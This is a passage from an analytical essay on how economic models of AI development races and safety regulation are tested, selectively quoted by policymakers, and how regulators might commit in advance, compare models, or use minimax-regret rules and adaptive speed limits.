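The assumption that safety can be measured on a single scale is harder to defend. Suppose that competition leads a developer to spend 10 more hours on faults that customers notice and 4 fewer on dangerous capabilities that they don't. If every hour counts equally, safety rises by 6. If an hour on dangerous capabilities prevents three times as much harm, safety falls by 2. Tsoy's result that competition increases investment in safety and the race models' result that it reduces safety could therefore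 both be true of the same company. Models that use a single scale can't reveal this, even if they all agree. On the evidence so far, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection holds for forecasts from AI race models, but the narrower, conditional claim about enmity still stands.

### How the main results have fared

The table shows how robust the direction of each result is, based on the modellers' own tests and on calculations that re-solve their models or a simplified version. "Mixed" means the direction held under some changes of that kind but not others.

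| Result | Other numbers | Other equations | Other moves or information | Another team's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak floor on specialists backfires | Passed | Mixed | Mixed | Failed |
| Public knowledge is more dangerous than private | Mixed | Mixed | Not faced | Not faced |
| Greater enmity raises risk | Passed | Passed | Passed | Not faced |
| Too large a reward for warnings raises accident risk | Mixed | Mixed | Not faced | Not faced |
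| Extra resources turn harmful above a critical number of firms | Passed | Failed | Not faced | Failed |
| Dearer compute reduces risk only above a cutoff | Passed | Passed | Not faced | Not faced |
| A less dangerous technology can start a race | Passed | Mixed | Passed | Mixed |
| The size of a catastrophe deters nobody | Passed | Not faced | Failed | Failed |
| An early pause lowers risk and a late one raises it | Passed | Mixed | Not faced | Failed |
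| Faster growth lowers total risk | Mixed | Mixed | Not faced | Failed |

A row without failures may only mean that few people have tried to break the result. The result about compute prices has passed every test so far, but Jensen and colleagues ran all of them and used the same equations for performance and safety each time. Backfiring has a worse record partly because it has been put through every kind of test, and those tests have given regulators a better idea of when to expect it.

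## How policymakers choose among models and what would discipline the choice

Most of these results hold under some assumptions and fail under others, so a policymaker who already favours a policy can usually find a model that supports it. Robustness tests do little to prevent this, because the policymaker chooses which paper to read and what to quote from it.

### Fitting a model to a preference

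An adviser who opposes a safety floor for specialists could use Laufer and colleagues' equal-split example, where a floor of 0.45 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.45. An adviser who supports the floor could instead assume that a product is only as safe as the weaker firm's contribution, in which case the same floor raises safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Both calculations are correct, and either assumption would sound reasonable in a briefing.

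A conditional result is easy to quote selectively. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and went on in the same sentence to recommend limiting the number of competitors. A company that wants cheap computing power could quote the first half and omit the recommendation, which it might like much less.

People can also accept the same model and disagree about which parameter values fit the real world. In the small model of firms that split resources between speed and safety, with four developers, extra resources make AGI safer only if each developer would lose less than half as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from a safe win. Nobody has measured that ratio, so each side can choose a value that supports its position.

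Emery-Xu and colleagues argue for disclosing capabilities while progress is uncertain. Their argument leaves the same freedom to describe progress in whichever way supports a preferred policy. A government that wants disclosure can describe AI as a young field full of surprises, while a developer that prefers secrecy can say that progress now comes from running known methods on more computers.

### Chameleon models and their defenders

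In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model in finance or economics a chameleon when its assumptions have only a doubtful connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there without enough scrutiny.

Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, reproduces Pfleiderer's account of how a model's conclusion enters the policy debate without anyone comparing its assumptions with the facts. An economist, Q, builds a model in which X follows from certain assumptions. Other people write "Q shows that X" and leave the assumptions out. If a sceptic challenges the assumptions, X's supporters reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X should be taken seriously until someone tests it and finds it false.

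One of Pfleiderer's examples is a model by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz in which banks do best to borrow heavily. DeAngelo and Stulz assume that banks can make their assets riskless. The conclusion follows from that assumption, but we can learn little from it about how much real banks should borrow, since their assets can lose value.

The reply that all models are unrealistic goes back to Milton Friedman, who argued that economists should judge a model by its predictions. *Chameleon models* (mathbabe, 2014) argues that whether this standard is appropriate depends on how people use the model, and that assumptions matter more when the stakes are larger. Friedman's standard is particularly hard to apply to a model of human extinction, because nobody can check its main prediction and then revise the policy.

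Other economists defend simple models without claiming that they predict. Robert Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) treats a model as an imaginary world that could plausibly exist. If a mechanism works in that world, and the real world resembles it closely enough, the mechanism may work in the real world too. *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014), by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, treats a model as a case, like a historical episode or an experiment. An adviser can ask which of these cases the current problem most resembles.

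In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik accepts that economics has many models with conflicting conclusions and says the skill lies in choosing the right one for a particular setting. He recommends checking a model's critical assumptions, its mechanism and its implications, including those it was not built to explain. For the backfiring model, that means checking whether the specialist really can replace the generalist's missing safety work, and whether generalists have cut back after earlier rules.

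A model can also disprove a universal claim. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* includes a defence of models as counterexamples, which adds that their importance depends on how plausible the assumptions are and how robust the result is. One worked case in which a safety rule backfires is enough to refute "any safety rule is better than none", but not enough to support "this safety rule is worse than none".

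Laufer and colleagues make the more modest kind of claim. They compare their model with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Tragedy of the Commons, which gave researchers a name for a mechanism and led to later measurement. They ask readers to treat the findings as "model-based existence results, rather than direct policy prescriptions", and say the model is too abstract to help choose between taxes and product liability. It becomes a chameleon only if other people apply its results to policy while ignoring these limits.

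### How officials read evidence

Experiments give some reason to expect policymakers to favor models that fit their political views. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Some participants saw a table of results for a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of minimum wages on poverty. About 65 percent of the World Bank staff read the skin cream table correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the minimum wage table. The errors tended to follow participants' political views.

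Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran similar experiments with 954 Danish politicians in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019). The politicians compared satisfaction figures for two service providers. When one was labelled public and the other private, they often misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation. Prior attitudes had more influence when politicians received more evidence, although the researchers had expected more evidence to correct the misreading.

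Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their attitudes and less on the information they were given. A committee that requires a minister to explain the choice of a model may therefore get a better defence of that choice without changing it.

Two other approaches worked better. Discussion among colleagues reduced some of the biases that Banuri et al. measured. In a 1984 experiment on the death penalty, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students to consider whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This reduced bias, but telling students to be fair did not. Because the participants were students, the effect on officials is less certain.

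Officials do respond to evidence when they have little stake in the answer. In an experiment covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Officials have a greater stake in AI regulation, as they do in the minimum wage. A motivated reader can also find more to reject in a model than in a table of results, because every assumption is open to challenge.

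### From the journal to the headline

Press coverage of the backfiring paper quickly dropped the conditions on its result. Yildirim covered the paper for Gizmodo the day after publication, and PYMNTS followed within days with *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, which relied partly on the Gizmodo article.

| Point in the published paper | Yildirim | PYMNTS |
|---|---|---|
| Backfiring comes from rules aimed mainly at specialists | In the text, not the headline | In the text, not the headline |
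| It happens only when the floor is at or below existing safety | Omitted | Omitted |
| The range of harmful floors can be narrow | Omitted | Omitted |
| Weak floors on both firms can also backfire | Omitted | Omitted |
| The findings are not policy prescriptions | Omitted | Omitted |

Both articles explain that the evidence comes from a theoretical model and report that stronger rules can help. But Yildirim also writes that developers "tend to cut corners" on measures such as third-party audits when rules target downstream companies. The paper contains no observations of developers, and its model represents safety as a single number and does not include audits.

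The fourth row matters because both articles present rules for the whole supply chain as the solution, but covering both firms helps only if the floors are high enough. In the equal-split example, with floors of 0.05 on the generalist and 0.45 on the finished product, the generalist still does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

Laufer and colleagues' findings can be quoted selectively. In the abstract of the first version of the paper, they write that the effect "persists across a wide range of settings", while in the published version they say the band of harmful floors can be narrow. Both statements are accurate, because the effect appears in many versions of the game but only at some floors in each.

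 Both statements are accurate, because the effect appears in many versions of the game but covers only some floors in each.

Opponents of regulation could cite the paper as proof that a proposed rule would make AI more dangerous, while supporters could cite it as proof that the rule should be stricter and cover the developers of general-purpose models. Each side already makes a similar argument on other grounds. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) call weak regulation as bad as none. They worry about a federal law that requires basic disclosures, blocks stricter state rules and makes the industry look properly regulated.

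Neither argument depends on a generalist withdrawing safety work, so the backfiring model supports neither. The model also leaves out how a weak rule affects later politics. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a forum post by a supporter of strong rules, notes that weak rules could make stronger ones seem normal or reduce the willingness to regulate further, and finds the evidence unclear.

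There is little public sign that officials have used these models. No hearing, consultation or lobbying campaign is known to have depended on the backfiring result. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, opened his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee by arguing that European rules and American state laws were squeezing AI companies, which is a claim about the burden of regulation, not free-riding. Officials may still have used the models in private briefings, which leave few citations.

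In the model's equal-split example, a floor that backfires costs the specialist most of its profit and benefits the generalist, so specialists would have a reason to publicise the result and generalists a reason not to mention it. Laufer and colleagues point to a possible parallel in California, where online platforms spent record amounts to pass Proposition 22, which gave drivers modest benefits but classified them as contractors.

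### Saying in advance what would count

A regulator can limit its own freedom to choose by announcing, before it collects any data, which measurements would place the world on each side of a cutoff. Suppose it plans a floor for medical chatbots, and generalists receive half the revenue. In the equal-split example, floors backfire if they lie between 75 and 100 percent of the existing safety level. The regulator could publish this table before testing any products:

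| Floor as a share of measured safety | What the model predicts | Announced response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | No effect | Raise the floor or drop it |
| 75–100% | Safety falls | Raise the floor or add a strong duty on generalists |
| Above 100% | Safety rises, unless firms leave | Go ahead and monitor exits |

The announcement also has to cover measurement error. If the safety tests may be off by 10 percent either way, a floor that appears to be at 70 percent of existing safety could be from 64 to 78 percent. A regulator that had not said in advance how it would handle this uncertainty could still pick the answer it preferred.

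Medicine offers some evidence that advance commitments change what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, after registration of the main outcome became standard, only 2 did. Other things changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is a small example of the benefit in AI research. Its two main predictions failed, and readers know this only because the researchers had registered them.

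Committing to the tests and cutoffs in advance forces both sides to argue about the tests before they know whom the results will favour. The model may still be wrong, and firms that know the cutoffs may try to influence the measurements.

Publishing the code also helps, because critics can then change an assumption and see what happens, as they can with the code Laufer and colleagues have released. But the final model's code doesn't show which variants the modellers tried and dropped. In the earlier example of models that agree, one model that produces an effect raises the probability that the effect is real from 50 to 83 percent. If the modellers built ten independent variants, each with the same 20 percent chance of a false result, and published only one that worked, the probability rises to just 53 percent, because at least one of the ten would succeed 89 percent of the time even if the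 effect weren't real. A list of failed variants would help readers tell whether a published result came from a single attempt or was picked from many.

### Rival teams and shared comparisons

A government could also commission models from teams that disagree. George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024) studied 71 research teams that had used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, because they made different choices about research design. A single commissioned team could therefore bias the answer without being dishonest.

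Two teams with opposing results would be more useful if they had to agree on how their models differ. Tsoy's and Laufer's teams, for example, could change the differing assumptions one at a time until their results matched, then look for evidence on the assumption that caused the disagreement.

Climate economists have for decades made larger comparisons, in which many teams run the same scenarios. In 2010 a US government group used three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. The group gave all three the same assumptions about population, income and the climate's sensitivity, so any remaining differences had to come from the models themselves.

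Politicians still chose the answer. The Obama administration's central estimate for 2020 was about \$50 a ton. The first Trump administration used the same three models but counted only damage within the United States and discounted the future more heavily. Its estimates ranged from about \$1 to \$7. Another model comparison would not have caught either choice, because neither was a technical error.

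Agreement among the climate models was also weaker evidence than it looked. Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that the models' formulas for economic damage at high temperatures had almost no basis in theory or data. In large collections of climate scenarios, some teams contribute many more scenarios than others, so the share of scenarios that reach a conclusion is a poor measure of how likely that conclusion is.

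A comparison of AI governance models would have the same problems. It could count Gan's two papers on slowing development as separate evidence for an early pause, even though they share their main equations. Averaging the results would be worse. If a policy cuts risk by 10 points in one model and raises it by 10 in another, the average is zero, which matches neither model. A useful comparison would report the direction of the effect in each model and the assumption that reverses it.

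### Choosing a rule that no model condemns

A regulator that can't tell which model is right can look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. One method, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. A policy's regret in a model is the difference between its result and the best result any policy achieves in that model.

The table applies this to three safety floors on the finished product. In the first model, either firm's safety work can replace the other's. In the second, the product is only as safe as the weaker contribution, and a floor of 1 ends production. Each policy's score is the safety of the resulting product, or zero if there is no product.

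| Policy | Score if efforts are substitutes | Score if the weaker effort decides | Regret in each model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Floor of 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 and 0 | 0.55 |
| Floor of 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 and 0.45 | 0.45 |

A regulator using minimax regret would choose the strict floor, but one who wanted the best worst-case score (the maximin criterion) would choose the weak floor because it never scores below 0.45.

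The regulator could reduce regret further by applying the strict floor in 55 percent of fields and the weak one in the rest. The largest average regret would then be about 0.25, and the results would show which model fits better. This works only if the fields don't share a base model, since otherwise the rule in one field would affect safety in the others.

Real problems have too many possible cases to list in a table. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) treats the problem as a game between a policymaker, who picks a rule, and an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks a case in which that rule does badly. An algorithm repeats the game until the rule's largest regret is close to the lowest achievable. The policymaker can use prior knowledge to restrict nature's choices.

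That restriction also lets the policymaker slant the outcome. Dropping the second model from the table leaves the strict floor with no regret. If the policymaker instead scores the loss of the product as −0.2, because patients would lose a useful service, the strict floor's largest regret rises to 0.65 and the method recommends no floor. The same table can support a strict rule, a weak rule or no rule, depending on the criterion, the cases and the value of a lost product. A regulator could make this harder to exploit by letting each side nominate a case before anyone calculates the results, and by publishing how the recommendation changes when each case is left out.

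### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) derives a policy that protects against a different kind of ignorance. The regulator doesn't know what a firm has learned about its technology or how much the firm cares about harm to others. The firm learns by waiting and by irreversibly scaling up the technology.

One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. That path becomes a cap, which changes as new evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

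A simplified example that leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence shows why this works. At full scale, the technology is worth 1 to society if it is good and −2 if it is bad, so society breaks even when the chance that it is good is two-thirds. The firm bears only half the harm, so it breaks even at one-half. If the regulator puts the chance at 60 percent, deployment would lose 0.2 on average, so the regulator sets the cap at zero. If new evidence raises the chance to 70 percent, deployment would gain 0.1 on average, and the regulator lifts the cap.

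The firm may know more than the regulator. If it holds back, it must think the chance is below one-half, and at those odds society would want it to hold back too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore raise the average gain above 0.1 but cannot lower it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better guarantee than the speed limit across everything the firm might know and all the preferences they allow. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

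The guarantee concerns the worst-case payoff, so it doesn't account for missed benefits. With the cap at zero, society gives up a gain of 1 if the technology turns out to be good, even if the firm already knew it was. The proof also requires the firm to be at least as willing to gamble as society. A more cautious firm, perhaps one that fears for its reputation, might hold back when society would benefit from deployment. The model also has only one firm, so the theorem doesn't cover a rival that speeds up when the regulated firm slows down.

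Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They consider the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, and suggest that policy action may still be some way off. In the example, though, an official who thinks the technology has a 65 percent chance of being good would forbid deployment, while one who thinks it has a 68 percent chance would allow it in full. Both could cite the theorem, so the regulator would need to publish both the limit and the evidence behind its estimate.
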